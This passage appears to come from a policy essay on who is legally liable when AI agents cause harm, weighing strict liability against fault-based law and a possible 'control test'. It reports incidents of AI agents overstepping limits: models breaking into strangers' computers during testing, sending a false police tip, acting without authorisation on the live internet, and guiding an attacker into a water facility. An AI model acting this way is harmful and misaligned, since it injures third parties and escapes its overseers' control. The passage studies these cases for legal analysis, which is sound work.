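The Trump administration supports holding AI developers liable under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

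Bessent's statement describes something close to strict liability, but existing American law mostly requires fault. Eastland reports that some legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether developers or users are responsible for harm. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable. If the administration wants the creators to pay in such cases, it will probably need the kind of legislation it has resisted.

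On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. According to Stanciuc, the warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Immediate disclosure would help victims who do not know that an agent has entered their systems, but the warning does not give them a right to compensation.

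State officials may have more success using existing law. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, a possible step towards cases under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. The dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI that Axios describes concern other alleged harms from ChatGPT, including deaths and mental distress, so they would not determine who pays when an agent being tested breaks into a stranger's computer.

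### Why these are easy cases for a control test

In the OpenAI case, the developer trained the models, ran the agents and chose the task, so there was no separate customer or deployer who could have granted an unnecessary permission or changed the instructions. Anthropic's case was almost as simple, because only Irregular could share the blame. Any useful control test would identify the responsible company in cases this simple, so success here is weak evidence that the test would work for a clinic's booking agent.

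An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is a somewhat harder case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. Here too the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access. If the model was running on Anthropic's computers, both organisations could have stopped it. A court would have to weigh the institute's choice to connect the model against Anthropic's ability to monitor it. The court might also hesitate to put much of the loss on an independent tester, because other testers might then stop doing this work.

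Deliberate misuse is an even harder case. Kurt Gaudette, of the cybersecurity company Dragos, told the Senate hearing about an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. An attack like that could cause physical harm, so the danger rule would apply more strongly than in the Hugging Face case. Under a control test, strict liability would depend on whether the attacker used a hosted model or a private copy of an open-weight one.

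The tests also provide little evidence on whether strict liability makes developers more careful. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests for this kind of behaviour, strengthened its monitoring and set requirements for outside companies that run its models without safeguards. It did so without a strict liability rule, perhaps because of publicity, the threat of lawsuits on other grounds or its own concern about safety. But it made these changes only after the break-ins, so they are not good evidence that incentives were strong enough beforehand.

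The known cases are also not a representative sample of what agents do. Anthropic had kept records of its tests, so it could find break-ins that the victims had missed. If someone's private copy of an open-weight model broke into a company in the same way, the developer would have no records to search, and the company might never learn that an AI agent was involved.
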